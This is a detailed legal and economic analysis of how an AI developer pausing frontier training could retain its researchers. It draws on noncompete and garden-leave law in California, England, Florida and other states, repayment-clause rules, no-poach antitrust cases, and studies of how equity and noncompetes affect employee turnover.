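An employer also cannot get the effect of a noncompete by defining its secrets very broadly. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trading firm's confidentiality terms would have barred a former employee from ever working in securities again. The Court of Appeal held that the terms operated "as a de facto noncompete provision" and voided them, according to National Law Review. An AI company that claimed everything its staff know about language models as confidential would have the same problem.

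AI companies have so far found it hard to win trade secret lawsuits against the rivals that hire their staff. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets by hiring its employees, but Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once and that the judge did not allow another attempt. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the people it hired.

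The ruling was about OpenAI's responsibility, so a former employee who copies files can still be liable. If Apple can prove the allegations in its suit over OpenAI's treatment of job candidates, it will have the evidence of the recruiter's own conduct that xAI's complaint lacked. But the old employer will probably never find out about a secret that a researcher merely mentions to a new colleague.

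### England

English law also treats noncompetes as void unless they are reasonable. The employer must have a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and the restriction must go no further than reasonably necessary to protect it. Courts judge reasonableness as of the day the parties signed. If a clause is too wide, a judge may be able to strike out the excessive words and enforce the rest, as the Supreme Court did with a six-month noncompete in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019).

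Garden leave is much stronger in England than in California, because an employee usually can't avoid it by leaving without notice. In *Sunrise Brokers v Rodgers* (2014), a broker left for a competitor without giving the notice his contract required, and his employer refused to treat the contract as over. The employer had stopped paying him, but the Court of Appeal still upheld an order keeping him from working for the competitor, because he was the one refusing to work. Google DeepMind has used garden leave in Britain.

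However, English employers that reassign researchers during a pause may lose the ability to enforce their noncompetes. If an employer seriously breaches the contract, the employee can resign and is normally freed from the noncompete too, a rule that goes back to *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909). Moving a researcher from model training to security work could be such a breach if the contract doesn't allow it. A company that wants to be able to redeploy researchers and still enforce their noncompetes should write broad job descriptions before it pauses.

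The UK's rules on noncompetes may soon change. On 9 October 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate so that noncompetes are no longer a "drag on innovation" (quoted in Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes a plan to restrict the clauses, possibly without banning them. Finance and consulting groups quickly asked the government to reform the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later that month did little to clarify the government's plans, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

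For a pausing AI company, how the law treats garden leave matters more than how it treats noncompetes. The Department for Business and Trade expects a ban on noncompetes to push firms towards garden leave, as does Ward-Brennan (2026) in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that Inherent Labs, an AI company founded by former Google DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 20 start-up founders against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Сизов also reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods. A reform that covered both noncompetes and garden leave would bring the rules in London much closer to those in San Francisco.

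### Other American states

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on most noncompetes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in 2025, and Vaquill AI reports that the rule was formally removed on 12 February 2026. That leaves the decision to the states, which are moving in opposite directions.

Florida has gone furthest in the employer's favour. Its CHOICE Act of 2025 covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, which would include almost any AI researcher. The employer may require up to four years' notice and must pay base salary and benefits throughout, but it can require the employee to work only during the first 90 days. If the employee tries to start another job during the notice period, a court must issue a preliminary injunction, which the employee can get lifted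 only with clear and convincing evidence. The employer must tell the employee in writing that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least seven days to consider the agreement.

Four years of garden leave is far outside normal American practice. Steinmeyer and Rasnick, writing before the act, said garden leave typically lasts 30 to 90 days and warned that employees might challenge anything much longer than six months as involuntary servitude. The statute requires pay and releases the person from work, which addresses some objections but still leaves room for constitutional challenges.

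Massachusetts permits noncompetes of up to a year. The employer must pay at least half of the person's highest base salary from the previous two years, or provide something else both sides have agreed on. Steinmeyer and Rasnick point out that although the statute uses the term "garden leave", the job has already ended, so the arrangement is really a paid noncompete. These noncompetes don't bind people who are laid off, so a Massachusetts company that laid off its capabilities team during a pause would free the whole team to work for competitors.

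Even in states that allow paid noncompetes, judges may shorten them or decline to enforce them. In *Estée Lauder v. Batra* (2006), a federal court in New York shortened a 12-month noncompete to five months. *Baxter v. Morris* (1992) involved a research scientist, so it is closer to an AI lab's situation. The court declined to enforce a one-year paid noncompete because an order against disclosing confidential information already protected the company's secrets.

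Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, will soon join California in banning noncompetes. For now, employers there can use them with employees who earn at least about $126,859 a year, the 2026 threshold given in National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) makes all noncompetes void from 30 June 2027, regardless of when they were signed. An employer that threatens to enforce one will owe the employee $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

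The new Washington statute doesn't mention garden leave, and it requires courts to read its exceptions narrowly. A Washington employer with a long notice clause will have to wait for a court to decide whether the clause is enforceable. Illinois law, by contrast, expressly excludes paid notice periods from its definition of a noncompete, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes.

### One resignation in three cities

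Suppose only one company has paused development, and a senior researcher there with a base salary of $600,000 resigns on a Monday. She plans to start the next week at a rival that hasn't paused. She has copied no files.

In San Francisco, she has an ordinary contract with no fixed term. The company can close her accounts that morning, remind her of her duty of confidentiality and offer her money to stay. If she declines, she starts the new job on schedule. If the company later finds evidence that she used its secrets, it could go to court, but it can't stop her from taking the job just because of what she knows. A fixed-term contract signed before the pause might have given it more power.

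In London, her contract requires six months' notice and allows garden leave. The company can refuse her immediate resignation, pay her $300,000 to stay at home for the six months, and ask a court for an injunction if she tries to start another job. A reasonable noncompete might add some months, although many contracts subtract the time spent on garden leave. She could argue that the pause changed her job so much that the company broke the contract first.

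In Miami, with a valid four-year agreement, the company could keep her from joining the rival until late 2030 for $2.4 million in salary, plus benefits. That is less than the largest one-year bonus in the earlier invented example. The company can also shorten the notice period by giving her 30 days' warning, so it needn't guess how long the pause will last. But it would be paying her not to work, and it would not have her help if training resumed. Researchers with other offers might refuse to sign such an agreement.

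If the rival's office is in San Francisco, the researcher may move there and ask a California court to void the agreement under section 16600.5, while her employer asks a Florida court to enforce it. Both courts could grant the requests. The rival would then have to decide whether to hire her in defiance of a Florida injunction, and a large company with staff or customers in Florida might well decide not to.

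## What the law says about bonuses, equity and agreements not to hire

In California, an employer may make a payment depend on staying, but it generally may not reclaim earned pay from a researcher for joining a rival. Whether a retention scheme works during a pause therefore depends on when the researcher earns the money.

### Pay that depends on staying

The leading case on conditional pay is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company shares at a 25% discount. The shares would become fully his after two years. He resigned in March 1996 and lost all 82 of them, along with the pay he had given up to get them. He sued under the state's Labor Code, which requires employers to pay departing staff everything they have earned.

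The court ruled against him because he had agreed that the shares would be his only if he stayed for two years, so he had never earned them. The same reasoning applies to cash bonuses and ordinary vesting. The court treated vacation pay differently. Vacation pay builds up daily because it is compensation for past work, and an employer can't cancel it by requiring people to still be employed on a later date. If a company describes a pause bonus as thanks for last year's work, an employee who leaves could therefore argue that they have already earned it.

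An employee who is dismissed without good cause before a bonus falls due, rather than resigning, may be entitled to at least a proportionate share, according to state guidance that the California Supreme Court quoted. A company that promised everyone a bonus at the start of a pause, and then laid off the people it couldn't redeploy, might still owe them part of the money.

### Pay that an employee has already earned

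In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp* (1965), the California Supreme Court held that a pension plan clause ending payments to a former employee who joined a competitor was void under section 16600, California's ban on noncompetes. Michael Muggill had met every requirement for a pension when he left the company in July 1960. He went to work for a competitor that October, and in December the committee that ran the plan ended his right to payments.

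The court treated the prospect of losing a pension as a restraint because it deters people from competing, even though nobody had forbidden Muggill to take the new job. It relied on an older case about a retiring employee who had sold his shares and agreed to pay the buyers $5,000 if he worked for a competitor. Because he would owe that sum, he was "not as free to do so" as he would otherwise have been.

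A forfeiture-for-competition clause takes away pay or equity from someone who joins a competitor. After *Muggill*, a pausing company in California can't safely use one to reclaim a researcher's vested shares. A contrary federal decision, *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), is a weak basis for a retention plan. In that case, an appeals court let IBM pursue its claim to a former employee's option gains because the restriction was narrow, as Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures* describes. The California Supreme Court rejected the exception for narrow restrictions nine years later in *Edwards*, and the California Legislature wrote that ruling into the statute with *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023).

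Neither *Schachter* nor *Muggill* clearly settles what happens if a company offers new money to someone who is leaving. Suppose it promises a former researcher $50,000 for each month they stay away from competitors. It helps the company's case that the researcher hasn't yet earned next month's payment, but they would still lose money by joining a competitor. The company would be safer keeping the researcher on the payroll and making the payments depend on employment.

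### Delaware and New York

Delaware law is much friendlier to employers. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a term in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald's partnership agreement that let it withhold payments due to former partners if they competed with it. The court said that people may make "good and bad contracts" and that the law enforces both, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit*.

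The partners had lost money they hadn't yet received, but a second case later that year tested whether a company could reclaim money it had already paid. Robert Rutledge managed a plant in Florida for the car-parts company LKQ, on a base salary of $109,000. His share agreements required him to return his shares, or the proceeds if he had sold them, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within that period in 2021, and LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

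A federal appeals court found LKQ's separate noncompete too broad to enforce under Illinois law and asked the Delaware Supreme Court about the shares. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) answered that the *Cantor Fitzgerald* rule applies outside partnerships and also covers money already paid. Under that rule, the employee can choose to keep the benefit or compete, and courts don't review whether the clause is reasonable. Seitz left open a possible exception for a clawback so long and so costly that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice, but a researcher with a $12 million grant and a lawyer would probably not qualify.

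New York courts apply a similar "employee choice" doctrine, provided the employer was willing to keep the person on. In *Morris v. Schroder Capital Management* (2006), a fund manager resigned after his employer reduced his responsibilities, then argued that it had effectively forced him out. New York's highest court ruled that this argument succeeds only if the employer deliberately made working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would feel compelled to resign. A researcher in New York who resigned because a pause had moved them to safety work would probably not meet that test, and could lose deferred pay by joining a rival. Illinois courts instead check whether these clauses are reasonable, according to Ogletree Deakins.

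OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their share agreements might naturally specify Delaware law. That wouldn't help them much against staff in San Francisco, because California's protections apply wherever the parties signed. The same agreement might still bind staff in New York.

### California's restrictions on repayment clauses

Employers typically attach a repayment clause to sign-on and retention bonuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Claws Back* (2025). Similar clauses make workers repay the cost of their training. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) reports that these training clauses are becoming more popular as lawmakers propose bans on noncompetes. The California Legislature restricted both kinds of clause in *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) (AB 692).

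The restrictions took effect for contracts signed from 1 January 2026, but an amending law, AB 1697, has since suspended them for all of 2026. They now apply to contracts signed from 1 January 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026).

AB 692 bans contract terms that make a worker pay a debt to the employer, a training provider or a debt collector because the job has ended. It also bans terms that let any of the three start or resume collecting a debt for that reason. Nor can a contract impose any other penalty, fee or cost for leaving, including the cost of hiring a replacement, lost profits and visa expenses. An AI company that sponsors a foreign researcher's visa therefore can't bill the researcher for it when they resign.

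The law defines debt to include personal property as well as money, so it could cover a duty to hand back vested shares on leaving. Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions Require Employers to Review Repayment Agreements* (2026) suggests that it is unclear how far the law applies to equity. Ordinary vesting should be safe, because an employee who leaves early never earned the unvested shares and has nothing to hand back.

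The exception that matters most for a pause covers "discretionary or unearned" payments that are not tied to specific job performance. An employer can require repayment of such a bonus if it meets these conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The employer tells the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and allows at least five business days for it.
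- The sum owed carries no interest and shrinks in proportion to the time served. The retention period can't exceed two years from payment.
- The employee can choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead, with no duty to repay.
- The employee left entirely by choice, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

The exception originally covered only payments "at the outset of employment". That included sign-on bonuses but apparently not retention bonuses for existing employees, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026). It would have ruled out repayable bonuses for the people a pausing company most needs to keep. AB 1697 deleted the phrase, so a bonus for a current employee can now qualify on the same conditions.

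Two other exceptions could matter during a pause. One covers contracts for buying, leasing or financing a home, so a company could offer researchers housing loans that fall due when they leave. The other lets an employer recover the cost of up to 40 hours of holiday taken in advance. If a company gave unhappy researchers a year of paid leave, it couldn't use this exception to reclaim the year's pay from someone who then resigned.

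AB 692 lets a worker sue for actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For 400 people with the same unlawful clause, the minimum would be $2 million. That is small compared with the bonuses in the earlier invented example, but the repayment clause would also be void, and the company could lose its right to recover the bonuses.

Signing agreements in the last weeks of 2026 may not protect a company that expects to pause in 2027. Employees could still challenge such agreements on other legal grounds, warns Joy Rosenquist, an employment lawyer, in *California's TRAP Reset*. It is also unclear whether the new rules cover an agreement signed in 2026 and amended in 2027, as might happen if the pause runs longer than planned. Meeting the conditions from the start takes little effort and avoids the problem.

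### Paying in advance or at the end

Suppose a California company promises a researcher $1.2 million for staying through a 12-month pause, but the researcher resigns after nine months. If the company paid upfront under the new rules, the researcher repays $300,000 and keeps $900,000. If the bonus was payable only at the end of the pause, the researcher gets nothing.

Payment at the end therefore gives researchers a stronger reason to stay as the date approaches. After 11 months, resigning costs $100,000 under the upfront scheme and $1.2 million under the other, and a rival can easily cover the first sum. In the first days of the pause, the two schemes put almost the same amount at stake. The upfront bonus may still work better then, because researchers trust money they already have more than a promise from a company that has just stopped its main work. But if they leave, the company has to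 recover the money from people who may have spent it.

The two-year limit makes upfront payment awkward for a long pause. A five-year pause would need at least three successive agreements, and each renewal would give the researcher a chance to compare outside offers. AB 692 sets no such limit on payment at the end of a period, because the researcher has nothing to repay. The CHRO Association's *California Goes After Sign-On, Retention Clawbacks* (2025) lists payment in instalments or on the retention date as alternatives to repayment. The scheme described earlier, in which each month of the pause earns $100,000 payable a year later, should also be lawful if the agreement makes clear that the researcher must stay for that year to earn the money.

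A company concerned mainly about losing researchers to rivals might want to reclaim the bonus only from those who join one, and let a researcher who leaves for a university keep it. In California such a clause would probably be void, because it would make the researcher pay for competing. The company has to treat both departures alike, or waive repayment case by case and risk a claim that it is punishing competition.

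If the bonus falls due on the last day of the pause, the company needs another bonus or a new equity grant to keep the team through the restart.

### OpenAI and the threat to vested equity

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, believing this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

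Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI could exclude them from tender offers, for example, which were then almost the only way to turn the equity into cash. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

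No court ruled on the threat. It differed from the clause in *Muggill* because it applied to people who refused to sign, not to people who joined a competitor. Employees in California would still have had good arguments against it, since the state's courts treat shares awarded for work as wages and its Labor Code restricts employers from demanding a release of claims in return for wages already due. But someone with most of their wealth at stake may not want to test those arguments in court, and the threat seems to have kept many former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out.

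It ended because of publicity and the reaction of people OpenAI wanted to keep or hire. A pausing company would be more exposed to that reaction, because it would be asking staff to wait for bonuses and shares it controls while other employers were trying to recruit them. If it were seen using one leaver's equity as a threat, the people who stayed would have reason to doubt everything it had promised them, and a harsh clause might lose the company more researchers than it kept.

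### Why developers can't agree not to hire each other's staff

No-poach agreements, in which a company's rivals agree not to hire its employees, are usually illegal in the United States. Such an agreement would be the cheapest way to stop rivals from hiring a paused company's researchers, and Silicon Valley companies have already tried it.

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. Court records later showed that in 2005 Steve Jobs had told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring a single member of Apple's browser team would mean war. The companies settled at once. They paid no fine but promised that for five years they would not make such agreements.

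Employees then sued on behalf of about 64,000 technical staff, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and a seventh company, Lucasfilm, settled for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million offer from Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, then approved $415 million in 2015, roughly $6,500 a person before legal fees. The companies had mostly agreed not to approach each other's employees first, which is milder than refusing to hire them.

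The same kind of case would cost far more at today's AI salaries. If a no-poach agreement reduced the pay of 400 researchers by $500,000 each, their losses would be $200 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $600 million in damages.

The companies would also risk prosecution. In guidelines issued in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department warned that agreements not to recruit or hire each other's workers, or to fix their pay, may be crimes. Prosecutors have had trouble winning convictions in no-poach cases. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in 2022, and a judge acquitted six people from the aerospace industry the following year. Still, the chance of an acquittal would persuade few general counsels to approve such an agreement.

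Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete for researchers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that cited safety to defend such an agreement would be making much the same argument. An agreement to pause could raise the same difficulty, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

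Narrower restrictions can be lawful if a genuine joint project needs them. If three developers each lent ten researchers to a shared safety project, they might agree not to recruit those researchers while the project lasted. An agreement covering everyone at all three companies would go well beyond what the project needed.

A developer may decide by itself not to recruit from a paused competitor, as long as it has no understanding with that competitor or others. Each developer may set its own retention bonuses, but developers may not agree on a ceiling. They may lobby together for a law that requires a pause, because antitrust law protects joint petitions to government. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

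The main 2026 proposals deal with training and the use of new models. Neither the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law nor the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause followed by negotiations appears to include an antitrust exemption for hiring. If Congress let developers coordinate the timing of training runs, that permission wouldn't automatically extend to hiring, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

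A hiring exemption would also do less for a joint pause than it might seem, because the most dangerous recruiter is the developer that stayed out of the agreement, and it would have no reason to promise not to hire. An exemption would be most useful just before a restart, when one participant could hire away another's team to get ahead. It would also hurt researchers, who would lose their best outside offers while their own work was on hold.

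## Statistical studies of noncompetes and deferred pay

A retention scheme can comply with every statute and still make little difference to who leaves. Economists have tried to measure how far noncompetes and unvested pay change departures. Comparing one employer with another doesn't settle the question, because companies that hand out large option grants differ from others in many ways, and so do states that enforce noncompetes. Many of the better studies look for a sudden change in a law or an accounting rule that had little to do with the workers it affected, then compare those workers with similar people elsewhere:

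effect = (departures after − departures before, where the rule changed) − (departures after − departures before, where it did not)

Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affected both groups, such as a recession. The method, called difference-in-differences, gives a wrong estimate if something else happened at the same time, but only in the places where the rule changed.

### California, Michigan and Hawaii

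Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer compared job changes across 20 large metropolitan areas in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using a monthly government survey of American households. Computer workers in California changed employers more often than those in other states, as Marx, Strumsky and Fleming report in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008). California has banned noncompetes since the nineteenth century, so Fallick and his co-authors could not study the effect of a change in the law. They had no direct evidence that the ban caused the difference, and they warned that local culture might explain it.

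Marx and Fleming report in *Non-compete Agreements* that the difference appeared only in the computer industry. California's ban on noncompetes covers every industry, so it can't be the whole explanation. Fallick's team argued that job-hopping is most beneficial in a modular industry, where skills transfer easily between firms.

Michigan allowed a proper comparison of the periods before and after a noncompete ban ended. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature repealed some old antitrust statutes and apparently removed the ban without noticing. One local lawyer recalled, "We backed our way into it," and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned noncompetes.

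Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes, including California. They counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different organisation. Marx and Fleming report that job changes in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. In the 2008 draft, the fall was 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. Many checks also found a fall, but its size evidently depends on the statistical model.

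Noncompetes had the largest effect on specialists. In the 2008 draft, they reduced the rate of job changes by a further 12.4% for inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a narrow field. Marx and colleagues contrast a C++ programmer, who can find work in many industries, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers are mostly competitors. A researcher who knows how to train frontier models is in much the same position as the speech scientist.

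Patents are a rough guide to careers. They miss people who don't patent and jobs held between two patents, and they don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. After 1985, job changes in Michigan levelled off rather than falling, while they kept rising in the other states. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that Michigan would otherwise have followed the other states' trend.

From July 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses but left them legal in other industries. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used official employment records from 2013 to early 2017 to compare Hawaii's tech workers with workers in the state's other industries and with tech workers in other states. It also combined the two comparisons.

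Before the ban, about 91 of every 1,000 tech workers in Hawaii left their employer each quarter. The ban added about 10, a rise of 11%, in an estimate that combines two comparisons. The rise was 12.5% relative to tech workers in other states but only about 3% relative to all other industries in Hawaii. Balasubramanian and colleagues are reassured that the 12.5% is close to the 15.4% effect they take from the published version of the Michigan study. That 15.4% differs from the other figures given for the same event.

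The effect weakened with time, from about 11 extra departures per 1,000 workers in each of the first four quarters to about 7 in each of the next three. The ban didn't cancel existing noncompetes, so the early peak is hard to explain as the release of workers who had been waiting to leave. Perhaps some workers believed that it had cancelled them, or new employers became more willing to hire. Hawaii's job market is also small and isolated, and its law banned nonsolicitation clauses at the same time, so the estimate covers both changes.

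### Where people go, and what they believe

The Hawaiian records count a departure whatever its reason or destination, although the destination matters a great deal to a pausing company.

Marx and Fleming describe interviews that Marx conducted with 52 patent holders in the speech recognition industry. Of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs, a quarter also switched industries. People who had not signed one were considerably less likely to switch industries. Those who left the industry reported lower pay, fading skills and lost professional contacts. So a noncompete may do more to keep people from joining competitors than the modest change in departures suggests.

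No former employer had sued any of these people. They acted on what they thought might happen, so a clause can work without a court enforcing it. It is now hard for California employers to get even this effect lawfully, because the state forbids them to put void noncompetes in contracts.

Noncompetes can also push good people out of a region. After 1985, inventors became more likely to move from Michigan to states that still didn't enforce noncompetes, especially if they had an above-average number of patents. The pattern held even excluding moves to California. If an AI company put its most valuable researchers in London or Florida to use stricter contracts, some of them might prefer to work in San Francisco from the start.

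### Evidence from many states

The Michigan and Hawaii studies each cover one state, so anything peculiar to that state could distort the result. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) covers 73 changes in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014. Courts made about nine in ten of these changes. The researchers scored each state every year on how easily an employer could enforce a noncompete, then compared states whose scores changed with others in the same region.

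Stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduced both job changes and pay, especially in groups of workers who sign them most often. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness lowered average earnings by about 2%. The effect on pay grew for roughly three years after a legal change before levelling off. These are averages for the whole workforce, which is their main weakness as evidence about AI researchers. Estimates of the share of American workers with a noncompete range from 11% to 47%, and very few of those workers are research scientists.

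One finding is that where noncompetes are hard to enforce, workers' pay reflects the best job market since they joined their employer, presumably because outside offers let them negotiate a rise or move to a better job, while under strict enforcement it stays tied to conditions when they were hired. Noncompetes are hard to enforce in California, so a pausing company in San Francisco should expect to pay close to the current market rate to keep its staff, whatever they agreed to when they joined.

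Enforceable noncompetes also seem to keep workers who never signed one from changing jobs. *Mobility Constraint Externalities* reports that in states and industries where noncompetes are common and enforceable, even workers without them receive fewer job offers and change jobs less often. Its explanation is that recruiters face more uncertainty and higher costs, and that fewer people start companies. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that a change in one state's law affected pay and job changes just across the border.

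The newest noncompete bans are too recent to have produced results of this kind, and Washington's does not begin until June 2027. Recent research has instead used older legal changes to study inventors. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023, revised November 2025) found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes significantly reduced innovation, with the largest drop among the most novel patents. According to an article on ProMarket, innovation declined because inventor mobility and the spread of knowledge between firms fell sharply.

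Economists normally count the slower spread of knowledge as a cost of noncompetes, but during a pause the purpose is to slow the spread of knowledge about capabilities. Noncompetes would also slow the spread of safety research, unless they allowed people to move between companies for that work.

### What happens when unvested equity disappears

The most striking evidence on deferred pay comes from a change in American accounting rules. In the mid-2000s, a new standard, FAS 123-R, required companies to record employee share options as an expense, including older options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid some of this expense by letting the options vest early. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 firms that suddenly eliminated their vesting periods.

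Their chief executives could now leave with 33% more options, and their voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%. The rule took effect at different times depending on when each firm's financial year ended, which was close to random, so a general change in the executive job market is unlikely to explain the increase.

In their 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues reported slightly different numbers, with 767 firms and a rise from 6% to 19%. They estimated that a chief executive could keep additional equity worth $1.5 million. That is much less than the $7.5 million of unvested stock in the earlier invented example, but it seems to have changed a lot of decisions.

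However, *Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* describes the firms' decision to speed up vesting as voluntary. A board that already expected its chief executive to leave might have been more willing to agree to faster vesting, and the random timing of financial years removes only part of that problem. Some of the executives who left may also have already planned to leave a year or two later.

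Chief executives also differ from most employees in that their decisions can move the share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) points out that ordinary staff have almost no influence on it, so a company that gives them options is probably trying to do something other than raise the price, such as reduce turnover.

*The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked staff turnover at company workplaces after large option grants that covered much of the workforce. Turnover fell in the years after a grant. A company may choose to make a large grant when its prospects are good, and good prospects alone would persuade some people to stay, so the study used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options to check that the options were the cause. The data cover whole workplaces, so they can't show whether the people who stayed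 were the ones the company most wanted. In a 2014 draft of the paper, the effect was larger at market leaders, defined as firms with high profits, market share or stock market valuations for their industry.

A pause may well reduce the value of the options. An option is "underwater" when its owner would have to pay more than the market price to buy a share. The company can reprice it by lowering the purchase price, or by canceling the option and issuing a new one. The best-known study of how companies respond to a price fall, Carter and Lynch's *The effect of stock option repricing on employee turnover* (2004), compared firms that repriced underwater options in 1998 with firms that had underwater options but did not reprice them.

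Repricing options had little effect on whether executives left. Among other employees, it reduced turnover the following year by about 9% compared with what the researchers, Carter and Lynch, would otherwise have expected, according to NCEO's *Repricing Options Cuts Broad Employee Turnover, But Not for Executives* (2003). But they inferred departures by ordinary staff from the number of options that employees forfeited, which can mislead if the people who left held unusually large or small grants. Firms that repriced may also have treated their staff better in other ways that reduced turnover.

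A senior AI researcher with several outside offers and a large fortune may respond more like an executive than like the average employee. If so, restoring the value of the equity would do least to retain the people the company most needs to keep.

### Departures prevented and departures postponed

The study of broad option grants also found that turnover rose again in the third year after the grant, by as much as the total reduction over the preceding years. The options appear to have delayed departures but prevented few of them.

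A retention grant can get the company more work even if it only delays departures. In a hypothetical example, a grant persuades ten more people each year for three years to stay when they would otherwise have left, and all 30 leave in the fourth year. The company then has no more staff than it would have had without the grant, but the 30 have stayed an average of two years longer, which adds up to 60 extra years of work.

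*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used records for individual employees, whose vesting dates were partly random, to measure how much resignations bunched just after options vested. Shortly after vesting, the rate at which option holders quit rose by between 88% and 239%, to about 1.9 to 3.4 times the normal rate.

The bunching appeared only among people who left voluntarily, so layoffs that happened at the same time are unlikely to explain it. It was stronger among people whose options were worth more. Gong and colleagues calculate that the options delayed departures by three to five months. That estimate doesn't count anyone the options persuaded to stay for good.

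None of these studies tests a cash retention bonus, although a pausing company might well try one first. The closest comparison is probably a block of options that vests on a single day, since both give an employee a strong reason to stay until a set date and very little reason afterwards. Cash should retain people more reliably than options when the share price falls, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent the wave of resignations after the payment date.

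A delay of three to five months may be all that a company needs. It would cover the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes and, in a year-long pause by one company, the months when a leaver's knowledge is freshest. It would achieve much less in a joint pause of many years, when that knowledge stays current.

Companies usually address this problem with refresh grants, which they typically make at about the time when departures rebounded in the study of broad grants. Overlapping grants might keep postponing the rebound, but each one costs money, and the research doesn't show how many times this would work.

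With the usual monthly vesting, there is no large payment to wait for after the first year, so departures should bunch less, but someone who wants to leave also has less reason to stay another month. A company that expects to restart in June might want a large payment to vest in September, so that the team is still there for the first months of new work.

### Comparing the two tools

The estimates measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

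| People studied | What changed | Effect on departures |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors in Michigan | Noncompetes became enforceable | 8.1% fewer job changes, or up to about 20% fewer in other versions |
| Technology workers in Hawaii | New contracts could no longer include noncompetes | 11% more departures |
| Chief executives of 723 firms | Options vested early | Voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21% |
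| Staff who received broad option grants | The company made a large grant | Fewer departures at first, then an equal rise in the third year |
| Individual option holders | Options reached their vesting date | Resignations rose by 88% to 239% for a short time |
| Non-executive staff with underwater options | The company repriced the options | About 9% less turnover the next year |

Repricing and noncompetes each seem to change departures among ordinary employees by around a tenth. Unvested equity has a much larger effect on people who would lose a lot by leaving, at least until it vests. On this evidence, a company that could use only one of these tools on its top researchers would do better with equity, provided nobody else compensated them for what they forfeited.

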